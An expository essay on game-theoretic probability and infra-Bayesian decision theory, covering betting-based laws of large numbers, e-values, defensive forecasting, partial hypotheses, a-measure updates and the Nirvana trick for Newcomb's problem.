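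Reality picks outcomes directly and has no payoff, whereas nature in Wald's game picks a probability distribution and gains what the statistician loses. Reality may be hostile, helpful or indifferent to either of the other players, and Shafer and Vovk allow influences from outside the game to affect its moves. Their theorems hold for every sequence of outcomes Reality could choose, so they need no assumption about its motives.

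### The law of large numbers

Suppose Skeptic always buys εK tickets, where K is her current capital and ε is a fixed number no larger than 1/2. Each round then multiplies her capital by 1 + ε(y − p), so after n rounds it is

Kₙ = product over the rounds of (1 + ε(yᵢ − pᵢ)).

To turn the product into a sum, we take logarithms. For any t between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². Since (y − p)² is never more than 1,

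ln Kₙ ≥ ε Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) − ε²n.

If Skeptic's capital is at most C, then ln Kₙ is at most ln C. Dividing by εn and rearranging gives

average of (yᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ (ln C)/(εn) + ε.

Reality must therefore either keep the average error below this bound or let Skeptic multiply her money by more than C. The bound is lowest when ε = √(ln C/n), where it equals 2√(ln C/n). The table shows this minimum for C = 100.

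| Rounds | Best ε | Bound on the average error | Bound with a better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0043 | 0.0015 |

The last column is √(ln C/(2n)). It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the guarantee for Hedge. *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability* (2007) proves a betting version of the inequality.

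Skeptic may get rich well before the bound requires it. Suppose Forecaster sets a price of 0.5 on each of 10,000 days and ε is 0.02. A rainy day multiplies Skeptic's capital by 1.01 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.99. She ends with 0.61 times her starting capital if it rains on 5,000 days, 33 times if it rains on 5,200, and about 13,400 times if it rains on 5,500.

The argument so far only prevents prices that are too low. To prevent prices that are too high, Skeptic puts half her capital in a second account that bets against rain in the same way. This replaces C with 2C in the bound. She can also divide her money among infinitely many accounts with smaller and smaller values of ε. Her capital then grows without limit unless the average error tends to zero. *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers* suggests making ε proportional to the average past error, so that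 Skeptic bets more when the bias is larger.

The proof does not assume that the days are independent or that the weather has a probability distribution. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of quantum physics, calls the result surprising because Reality moves after seeing the bet. Reality can stop Skeptic from making money by choosing dry weather whenever she bets on rain and rain whenever she bets against it. But if Skeptic uses the accounts just described, these choices also make the average error tend to zero, because Reality cannot keep her poor without obeying the law of large numbers.

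The theorem leaves open whether Reality will obey the law or make Skeptic rich. To apply it to the world, Shafer and Vovk add the hypothesis that Skeptic has no reasonable chance of multiplying his capital by a large factor without risking bankruptcy. They regard this as an interpretation of the prices, not as part of the mathematics. Someone who accepts the hypothesis for a particular forecaster can expect that forecaster's average error to be small. If Skeptic gets rich, the hypothesis was probably wrong for those prices.

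### Testing by betting

Statisticians now use Skeptic's capital as a measure of evidence. An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis may be a set of distributions, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) requires this bound to hold under every distribution in the set. If Skeptic's bets are fairly priced under the hypothesis, Skeptic's final capital is an e-value.

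If a hypothesis is true, an e-value against it has at most a 1/20 chance of exceeding 20, by Markov's inequality. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the chance that Skeptic's capital ever exceeds 20, as *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains. An experimenter can therefore check the result after every observation and stop when the capital is large enough. Doing this with an ordinary 5% significance test would raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

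*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial that compares patients in pairs, one on the treatment and one on the control. The experimenter starts with $1 and bets a fraction λ of her wealth on the treated patient in each pair. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the treated patient does better in 120 of 200 pairs. Her wealth is then 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about $56, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect.

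With λ = 0.6, the same results would have left her with almost nothing. Choosing λ badly makes a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar bets, each chosen to make wealth grow as fast as possible on average.

### Defensive forecasting

Skeptic's strategies also show Forecaster how to set his prices. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), reversed the order of the first two moves. Skeptic now announces a function S(p), the number of tickets she will buy at each possible price, and Forecaster then picks the price. If S is continuous, he can always stop her from gaining:

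- If S(p) = 0 for some price p, he announces that price, and she places no bet.
- If S is positive at every price, he announces 1. A ticket that costs 1 can never make a profit.
- If S is negative at every price, he announces 0. Betting against rain at that price can never make a profit.

A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never zero is either always positive or always negative, so these cases cover every possibility. Skeptic's capital never rises, even if Reality works with her against Forecaster.

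The quality of the forecasts depends on the strategy that Forecaster defends against. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) works through a simple case in which he only has to match the total number of rainy days. Using the method, he forecasts with certainty whatever happened the day before. After T days, his average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of rain, although no single forecast is of much use.

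Calibration is a more demanding test. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when he says 0.3, and likewise for every other forecast. Skeptic can test this by covering the range from 0 to 1 with 20 narrow windows and opening two accounts for each, one for betting on rain and one for betting against it. Skeptic bets from an account only when the forecast falls in its window. The bets taper off toward the window's edges, which keeps the whole strategy continuous.

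Each of the 40 accounts starts with 1/40. Forecaster keeps the total at or below 1, so no account can grow more than fortyfold. We can therefore use the earlier bound with C = 40. If 10,000 forecasts fall in one window and ε is 0.02, the frequency of rain on those days differs from the average forecast by at most ln 40/200 + 0.02, or about 0.038. (Forecasts near the edge of a window count only in part.)

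Philip Dawid described a Reality that seems to make calibration impossible. It makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high. Against this Reality, the defensive forecasts approach 0.5. Vovk and colleagues point out that a continuous strategy cannot sharply separate forecasts just below 0.5 from those just above it, so the errors on either side cancel. A test with sharp boundaries would still detect the errors. To pass such a test, Forecaster has to randomise, and Reality must choose the weather without seeing the forecast that results. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomised forecasts can be calibrated against an adversary.

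Exact calibration is still harder against an adversary than when outcomes come from a fixed distribution. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) reports that the total error over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^0.543 in the worst case. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) studies a more lenient measure that, like Skeptic's tapered windows, lets errors at nearby forecasts offset each other.

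Vovk and colleagues tried a version of their method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of a rule that follows the running frequency. The forecasts moved towards 0 fairly quickly after the zeros began, then towards 1 when the ones began, with a pause around 0.5. Vovk and colleagues also warn that a forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring useful information, such as today's air pressure. Skeptic can correct this by making her bets depend on that information too.

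Perdomo and Recht extend the method to choosing acts with low cumulative regret against the best fixed act. *Defensive Generation* (2026) builds on the method to generate outcomes as well as forecast them. Kosoy later adapted the idea of forecasting against gamblers to incomplete models, which describe only part of what will happen.

### A prior set derived from prices

So far, Forecaster has set a price for everything that Reality decides, but often only some things have prices. Suppose a bookmaker in Ellsberg's three-colour game buys and sells tickets on red at 1/3 and offers no other bets. How much capital does Skeptic need to be sure of matching a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black?

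She needs 2/3 to guarantee at least as much as the bet on black pays. She sells one ticket on red for 1/3, which brings her capital to 1, and must pay 1 if the ball is red. She therefore ends with 1 if the ball is black or yellow and 0 if it is red. Less than 2/3 would not be enough, because if 30 of the 90 balls are red and 60 are black, the bet on black pays 2/3 on average, while tickets on red are fair, so her trades make no profit on average.

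Shafer and Vovk define the upper price, or upper expectation, of a payoff as the smallest starting capital that lets Skeptic cover it whatever Reality does. The lower price is the most she could pay for the payoff and still be sure, with suitable trades, of losing nothing.

| Bet | Lower price | Upper price |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

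The lower prices equal the values that maxmin expected utility gave these bets. Here the single price for red determines the prior set, so nobody has to assume one. The set consists of all distributions that give red a probability of 1/3. If the bookmaker sold tickets on red but never bought them, it would consist of all distributions that give red a probability of at most 1/3.

Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, explains the match as a minimax theorem. Skeptic chooses a betting strategy, Reality chooses a distribution P over outcomes, and Reality's payoff is the expected value of X minus Skeptic's winnings, where X is the payoff to be covered. If Skeptic moves first, the value of the game is the upper price. If Reality moves first, it must avoid any P under which some bet makes an average profit, because Skeptic would multiply that bet without limit. The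 remaining distributions form the prior set C. When the order of moves doesn't matter,

upper price of X = max over P in C of the expected value of X under P.

Frongillo finds both sides of this equation in the letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654. In his example, a player must win two more matches at even odds to collect $100. Pascal's method corresponds to covering the prize. Someone with $25 bets it all on the first match and, after a win, bets the resulting $50 on the second. Fermat's method is to count the four equally likely results, only one of which wins the prize, so the expected payoff is also $25. Because every match is at even odds, the set contains only one distribution.

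Frongillo proves the equality for games with a fixed number of rounds, under certain conditions, by extending the backward reasoning that Abernethy and colleagues applied to online learning. He marks the paper as work in progress and leaves open the case of infinitely many rounds.

His approach also limits which prior sets a game of many rounds can produce. Each set must let Reality follow one distribution through any given round and then switch to another in the set, a condition close to Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity.

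When the set is derived from prices, the decision-maker has to decide which prices to trust rather than which priors to include. The investor choosing between a fund and a deposit could narrow her set using the market prices of options on the fund, and she could test those prices by checking whether a betting strategy makes a large profit from them. If nobody offers any bets, every distribution remains in the set and she is back to maximin.

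## Infra-Bayesianism and partial hypotheses as the source of the prior set

Most agents have no bookmaker to supply prices, but they may still know something definite, such as that 30 of the 90 balls in an urn are red. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented in 2020, builds prior sets from claims of this kind. They developed it because Bayesian learning can fail when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses.

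### When no hypothesis is true

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a Bayesian learner with such a prior eventually predicts almost as well as someone who knows the truth. Their theorem, called the merging of opinions, requires only that the prior give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment, which is a slightly weaker condition than a grain of truth.

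Without this condition, the damage varies. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner who believes that coin tosses are independent and that every bias of the coin is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, this learner gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, this probability approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation.

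Now suppose the tosses come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses, the learner gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight tosses are all tails. After those eight, the probability has fallen to 6/17, or about 0.35, but the next sixteen tosses are all heads. The learner never settles on a good approximation, and each run of bad predictions lasts longer than the one before.

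Adding the doubling pattern to the hypotheses would fix this case but would not help against the Reality that Philip Dawid described, which always picks the outcome the learner thinks less likely. A world that contains a copy of the learner could do this by running the copy and reversing its answer.

Kosoy gave a more general reason in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent. The world contains the agent and other agents at least as complex, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the world exactly. In Kosoy's words, Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is simple to compute, because they give this false claim a probability of one.

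A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether learners need to be able to compute their hypotheses. Suppose someone labels every network by the same rule, which gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can find out which rule is in use by asking for the label of a network of n points in which every pair is linked, which is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied below the essay that the example was valid but such cases were contrived, and that nobody could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

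### Two learners who model each other

Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategies. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H, and wants to do well against every strategy in H. Suppose H contains only strategies that repeat a fixed mixture of acts. To do well against all of them, Alice has to adjust to what she observes, so her strategy is not in H and Bob's assumption about her is false. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad and natural class that includes strategies that learn to do well against every strategy in the class.

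*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 work and gives a small class of strategies that works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates up to some round, or forever, and defects for good once either player has defected. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, some best reply is also in the class, such as defecting one round before the opponent is likely to. But the class covers only this one game, whose rules the players know.

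A much larger class is possible with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used one to let Bayesian agents of equal power assign positive probability to each other's strategies. A program can ask the oracle which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering with a fair coin toss, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

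Wyeth and colleagues claim to solve the general problem this way. Kosoy objected on the AXRP podcast that the method is "very fragile" because the agents must agree on an oracle in advance. She and Pathak still describe the problem as open.

### Dutch-booking Bayesians

Gelb uses a four-step betting game to argue that a single prior can cost an agent money when the world contains a better predictor.

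1. There are two yes-or-no questions. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the four possible pairs of answers equally likely, and he is right about this.
2. Omega, a powerful predictor, knows the answers and how Bob would bet on each question. Omega picks one question to ask. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.
3. Bob has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever it is, once he hears the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 by betting on the likelier answer, so he bets.
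4. Whenever Bob would get at least one question wrong, Omega asks him such a question. He would get both right only one time in four, so his true expected payoff is 1.10/4 − 3/4 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks the four pairs of answers are equally likely, but her prior set allows any rule for Omega's choice. If she plans to bet on yes whichever question Omega asks, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Her worst-case expected payoff is then −$0.475, and every other pair of planned bets has the same worst case. Declining pays $0, so she declines.

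Strictly speaking, a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses for certain. Bob wins one round in four, so his overall loss is close to certain only over many rounds. He could also avoid the loss with a single prior, by believing that Omega's question depends on how he would bet. That belief is correct in this story, though Gelb considers it an odd view of cause and effect.

The example also depends on Omega foreseeing every bet. If Ingrid could choose her answers by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. She would gain $0.05 on average, so she would bet under the maxmin rule.

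### Hypotheses that leave things open

Ingrid's set is a partial hypothesis because it fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves Omega's behaviour open. Kosoy's usual example is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0. The corresponding set contains every distribution that makes this certain, whatever it implies about the odd-numbered bits. This set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set.

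The partial hypothesis makes no predictions about the odd bits, so it can be true even if no computer could generate them. A Bayesian prior over the members of the set would not have the same effect, because averaging the members under that prior gives a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits.

Unpredictable bits can also worsen predictions of the predictable ones. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes an example by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that gives simpler computable hypotheses more weight. Every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the method's own predictions determine the odd bits. The probability that the method assigns to the correct bit at even positions does not converge to 1. A normalised version, whose probabilities always add up to 1, does learn the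 pattern.

### Forecasting using incomplete models

Kosoy first worked out the idea for prediction. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, starts with any countable family of partial hypotheses, there called incomplete models. The main theorem is that some forecaster converges, with probability one, to every hypothesis in the family that is true. If μ is the true distribution and M is any hypothesis in the family that contains μ, then

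distance(forecast after n observations, M given those observations) → 0, with μ-probability 1.

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the forecaster converges to all of them. An adversary may choose everything these hypotheses leave unspecified, even in response to the forecasts. Convergence is measured by a version of the Wasserstein distance, rescaled as the sequence goes on so that it compares predictions about future observations. Convergence in this distance is weaker than the merging of opinions, which covers all future events at once. The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable.

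The proof extends defensive forecasting. Kosoy gives each hypothesis its own gamblers, whose bets make money if the hypothesis is true and the forecast conflicts with it. As before, the forecaster sets prices that stop the gamblers' total capital from growing.

For example, suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and a gambler who believes this starts with 1% of all the money. She stakes a tenth of her capital whenever a ticket on a repeat costs 0.8 or less, and gradually smaller shares at prices up to 0.9. The ticket always pays 1, so each bet at 0.8 or below raises her capital by at least 2.5%. Starting from 1% of the total, she can multiply her money by at most 100, so the forecaster can set the price at 0.8 or below at most 186 times. Other gamblers do the same at higher prices, and together they push the forecast towards certainty.

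A partial hypothesis can apply to every observation in a sequence, not just those at particular positions. If each observation is 0, 1 or 2, a hypothesis might be that each outcome always has a probability of at least 0.1. Kosoy notes that this covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

Kusum shows that a single Bayesian-style predictor can also learn many partial hypotheses if it has a reflective oracle. The proof covers hypotheses that give computable lower and upper limits for the probability of the next bit. It compares the predictor with a rival that moves the predictor's own forecast to the nearest limit whenever the forecast falls outside the permitted range. The oracle ensures that this rival is among the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor cannot do much worse. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more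 than ε is at most

(K + C) ln 2/(2ε²),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100 and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 3,470 misses over the whole infinite sequence. So for prediction, at least with this idealised device, partial hypotheses do not force a learner to give up its single prior.

However, an agent that acts needs more than accurate predictions. As Gelb notes, even a Bayesian learner whose predictions come true may hold false beliefs about what would have happened under another policy. Kosoy's forecaster also has to give a probability for everything, including matters that no true hypothesis covers. An agent that maximised expected utility with these probabilities could be relying on some whose accuracy the theorem does not guarantee.

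### From forecasts to policies

In 2020, Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Kosoy extended partial hypotheses to environments that respond to the agent. An environment gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history of acts and observations. A policy specifies an act for every history. A partial hypothesis is now a set B of environments, and an agent that relied on this hypothesis alone would choose the policy that achieves

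max over policies π of (min over environments e in B of the expected utility of π in e).

"Murphy" is the infra-Bayesian name for the imagined opponent who picks the worst environment in B. Kosoy said on AXRP that the use of convex sets comes from earlier work on imprecise probability, and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was connecting it with reinforcement learning.

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many partial hypotheses and a prior over them. It scores a policy by taking the worst case within each hypothesis and averaging the results:

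score of π = Σ prior(B) × min over e in B of the expected utility of π in e, summed over the hypotheses B.

Suppose the walker from the umbrella problem gives probability 0.7 to the hypothesis that it never rains on even-numbered days and 0.3 to the hypothesis that allows any weather. Before the walker sees any evidence, the acts score as follows.

| Day | Act | Worst case if even days are dry | Worst case if anything can happen | Score |
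|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Even | Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Odd | Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Odd | Leave it at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The walker leaves the umbrella at home on even days and takes it on odd days. The two hypotheses together are equivalent to one prior set in which the probability of rain on an even day runs from 0 to 0.3. (To update such beliefs while keeping plans consistent, Appel and Kosoy replaced the distributions with a-measures, which include a constant for branches already ruled out.)

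### What determines the set

In robust control, the agent builds a ball of priors by starting with a best guess and asking how far the truth might be from it. In infra-Bayesianism, the prior set comes from a partial hypothesis and contains exactly the distributions that make that hypothesis true, so there is no centre or radius to choose. The agent can also be wrong about a partial hypothesis, whereas its tolerance for error in robust control is partly a matter of taste.

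This works less well for the investor who is choosing between a fund and a deposit that pays 0.5%. The claim that the fund never loses more than 20% in a quarter may be true, but it allows a mean return of −20%, so she would never buy the fund on that basis. She could instead consider the claims that the mean is at least 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. If she gives each a weight of 1/4, the weighted average of these minimums is 0.75% and she buys the fund. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.4% and she keeps the deposit. She now has to choose hypotheses and a prior over them instead of a radius.

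Kosoy's results still require that choice. Both the 2017 forecaster and the learner in Kosoy and Pathak's bandit problem must start with a family of hypotheses. If the only true hypothesis in the family is the one that allows everything, the guarantee is no better than ordinary maximin. Kosoy defends the theory on the grounds that it needs a weaker assumption than Bayesian learning does, since the world only has to have some simple properties an agent can exploit and need not be simple to compute as a whole.

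Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Kosoy and Appel what in reality determines the set. He imagined a sequence whose even bits come from a fair coin and whose odd bits come from another agent, who may choose 1 slightly more often than 0. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1. Someone who allowed every probability, because they admitted they didn't know how the agent chooses, would never bet on an odd bit. Shah worried that people could pick a set to justify whatever they wanted to do, when the facts should decide which set is right.

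In reply, Kosoy distinguished crisp properties from fuzzy ones. A credal set is crisp, because the true distribution is either in it or not. The agent is guaranteed at least the worst-case expected utility over the set only if the true distribution is in it. Kosoy added that an agent with a crisp belief who values money linearly always does best to bet as much as possible or nothing. If the probability of a 1 is at least 0.52, a bet on 1 at even odds has a worst-case expected gain of 4 cents per dollar, so the agent stakes everything. If the probability can be anything from 0.45 to 0.6, the agent does not bet.

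A fuzzy property can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the guarantee then depends on how well the true distribution fits it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent stakes x dollars on 1 at even odds, and scores the stake by

min over p of [x(2p − 1) + 100(0.6 − p)²],

where p is the probability of 1. The first term is the expected gain, and the second makes it costly for Murphy to move p away from 0.6. The minimum is 0.2x − x²/100, so the best stake is $10. This guarantees an expected gain of at least 1 − 100(0.6 − p)² dollars whatever p is.

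The agent can now make the small bet that Shah described, but the formula has the same form as Hansen and Sargent's penalty, and the same question arises about how to choose its parameters. Replacing 100 with 50 halves the stake to $5, and the claim that the other agent slightly favours 1 does not determine which number is right.

Appel suggested keeping several hypotheses instead, including one in which the odd bits are completely open and another in which they are partly predictable. Appel expected an agent with these hypotheses to bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

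## How an infra-Bayesian agent updates and decides

An agent that tries a bet and drops it after losing has to revise its beliefs as evidence comes in. Updating every prior in a set by Bayes' rule made the player at Ellsberg's urn abandon her plan. Appel and Kosoy wanted an update that works for any prior set and keeps an agent to its plans. They concluded that a set of probability distributions holds too little information for this, so they attached two numbers to each distribution.

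### A-measures and infradistributions

An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant, and neither number can be negative. If f gives the payoff of every history on a scale from 0 to 1, the a-measure values f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. As evidence arrives, λ falls for distributions that gave the evidence a low probability, and b grows by the value of the branches that the evidence excludes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in a small working agent.

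An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that assigns to f the lowest value that any of its members assigns. Each member's value is a straight-line function of the payoffs, so the infradistribution's value is the lower envelope of these functions. The set must be closed and convex. It must also contain every a-measure that, for each f, assigns a value at least as high as some member does. Adding these a-measures never changes the minimum, and once all of them are included, any two sets that assign the same value to every f are identical. Constant payoffs of 0 and 1 must have values of 0 and 1, respectively.

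An infradistribution's value keeps, in some form, two of the four properties of Gilboa and Schmeidler's score for an act. It never falls when payoffs rise, and an even mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the average of their values. The value need not scale with the payoffs or rise by c when every payoff rises by c, because the infradistribution's members can have different constants. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore violate certainty-independence, and sometimes does after an update.

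### Mixtures and unions

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. To represent ordinary uncertainty, it uses a weighted mixture, in which Murphy picks one a-measure from each hypothesis and the agent averages them using its prior over the hypotheses. To represent Knightian uncertainty, it uses a union, in which the agent puts all the a-measures into one set and Murphy picks from the whole set.

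Suppose one forecaster gives the walker a 0.2 chance of rain and another gives a 0.6 chance.

| | First forecast | Second forecast | Even mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A walker who trusts the forecasters equally leaves the umbrella at home, while one who has no view about which to trust takes it. An agent can also nest the two operations. For example, the walker who put probability 0.7 on dry even-numbered days mixed two hypotheses, each of which left some of the weather for Murphy to choose.

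### The update

Suppose the agent learns that an event L has happened. Let g be the payoff its plan would have earned if L had not happened. The update changes each a-measure in two ways:

- It keeps only the part of λμ that lies on L, without scaling it back up.
- It adds to b the value that λμ gave to g outside L.

For any payoff f that the agent could still earn on L, the new a-measure gives f the same value that the old one gave the whole plan, with f on L and g elsewhere. This is true of every a-measure in the set, so it is also true of the minimum, and a plan that was best before the news is still best after it.

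The agent then renormalises by subtracting the value of getting 0 on L from each option's value and dividing the result by the difference between the value of getting 1 on L and the value of getting 0 there. This leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Renormalising is impossible only if that difference is zero, in which case nothing the agent could still get would affect its worst case.

In Ellsberg's urn, red has probability 1/3, black has probability q (since λ now has another meaning), and yellow has probability 2/3 − q, where q can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, each a-measure keeps 1/3 on red and q on black. If yellow would have paid 1, the a-measure's constant is 2/3 − q. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − q = 1 − q, which is lowest at q = 2/3, and a bet on black is worth q + 2/3 − q = 2/3. If yellow would have paid nothing, the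 constant is 0, and the bets on red and black are worth 1/3 and q.

| Option after "not yellow" | Worst case if yellow would have paid 1 | Worst case if yellow would have paid 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Take a certain 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

These are the values before renormalisation. In the first column the player bets on black rather than red, and in the second she bets on red. Both choices match the plan she had before the draw.

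If she kept the scale factors but dropped the constant b, the bets would be worth 1/3 and 0 in the first column too, and she would switch to red.

In general, if yellow would have paid y, a payoff of r on red and k on black is worth

(r + 2 × the smaller of k and y)/3.

Murphy fills the 60 unknown places with whichever colour pays less. With a prize of 1 on either colour, the player prefers black when y is above 1/2, prefers red when it is below, and is indifferent when it equals 1/2. Halving the prize on both colours while leaving y at 1/2 makes red worth 1/6 and black 1/3, so she then prefers black. This violates certainty-independence, under which scaling both bets down by the same factor cannot break a tie.

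### The price of consistency

The last row of the table shows that after a player learns that the ball is not yellow, her choice still depends on what yellow would have paid. If yellow would have paid nothing, she turns down a certain 0.9 for a bet on red, as if the urn had no black balls. If yellow would have paid 1, she acts as if it had no yellow balls. This is uncomfortable because her evidence about the urn is the same in both cases.

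The update thus keeps her choices consistent by letting payoffs she can no longer receive affect them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 pessimistic rule amounts to fixing g at the best possible payoff. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules preserve the plan by discarding some priors. The infra-Bayesian update keeps them all, and its result is usually not a credal set, because the scale factors and constants differ from one a-measure to another.

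This is tidier than deciding which priors to discard, but it does not avoid Siniscalchi's objection to beliefs that depend on lost payoffs. In his sunk-cost example, the infra-Bayesian player would also bet on black if she had paid the fee and on red if she had not. The updated set combines her view of the urn with what she stood to gain, so nobody can work out her view from the set without knowing those payoffs.

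The same dependence appears when an agent weighs several hypotheses. To update a mixture, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies that hypothesis's prior weight by the difference used in renormalising it. When every hypothesis is a single distribution, this difference is the probability the hypothesis assigned to the observation, and the rule is Bayes' rule. When hypotheses are partial, the difference measures how much the agent still has at stake.

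Suppose the player gives equal weight to the original hypothesis and to a precise one, under which the urn holds 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays nothing, the differences are 1/3 for the original hypothesis and 2/3 for the precise one, so hearing "not yellow" raises the weight of the precise hypothesis to 2/3. If yellow pays 1, the differences are 1 and 2/3, so hearing "not yellow" lowers it to 2/5.

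### Should an old plan bind?

A reader of Appel and Kosoy's first essay on the theory asked why the agent's earlier self should be right and its present self wrong. Kosoy replied that one could also ask why a Bayesian's beliefs today should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, given that priors are subjective. She said it is worth knowing how an agent would act if its earlier self could enforce its opinions. This leads to Bayes' rule for a single prior and to the infra-Bayesian update for an infradistribution.

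She also gave a more practical reason. Learning theorists judge an algorithm by guarantees stated in terms of its prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should keep judging its choices by that prior. She allowed for exceptions. An earlier self may have reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance if the later self has had time to run more computations.

The comparison with Bayesians is only partly fair, because an agent with a single prior can keep to its plan without considering payoffs in outcomes that have been ruled out. Someone building a learning agent has a good reason to want consistency, since the builder will judge the whole run from the start. That reason may not persuade a person who is already standing in front of the urn and has been offered 0.9 for certain.

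Another reader doubted that consistency matters much for an agent with limited computing power that sometimes has to replace its whole model of the world. The usual argument against inconsistency is that someone could exploit it by leading the agent back to where it began, but an agent that replaces its model may never return there. Kosoy saw no point in weakening a requirement that the theory already met, although she expected practical algorithms might use simpler updates.

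### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

The environments in a partial hypothesis cannot respond directly to what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. This is a difficulty in problems with a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds 1. A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Aryal and colleagues use these payoffs:

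| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

If Murphy may choose either column, taking one box guarantees 0 and taking both guarantees 1, so a maximin agent takes both. But if the predictor is always right, taking one box yields 10 and taking both yields 1. The hypothesis leaves out the fact that the prediction matches the choice.

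Appel and Kosoy model a predictor with a device they called the Nirvana trick. They build one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, with that prediction fixed in the environment. The agent receives an enormous reward, N, whenever it acts against the prediction.

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | N | 10 |
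| Take both boxes | N | 1 | 1 |

Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent, so it always avoids N. That requires predicting the agent's choice correctly, so the agent takes one box. The agent never expects to collect the reward, which serves only to deter Murphy from predicting wrongly.

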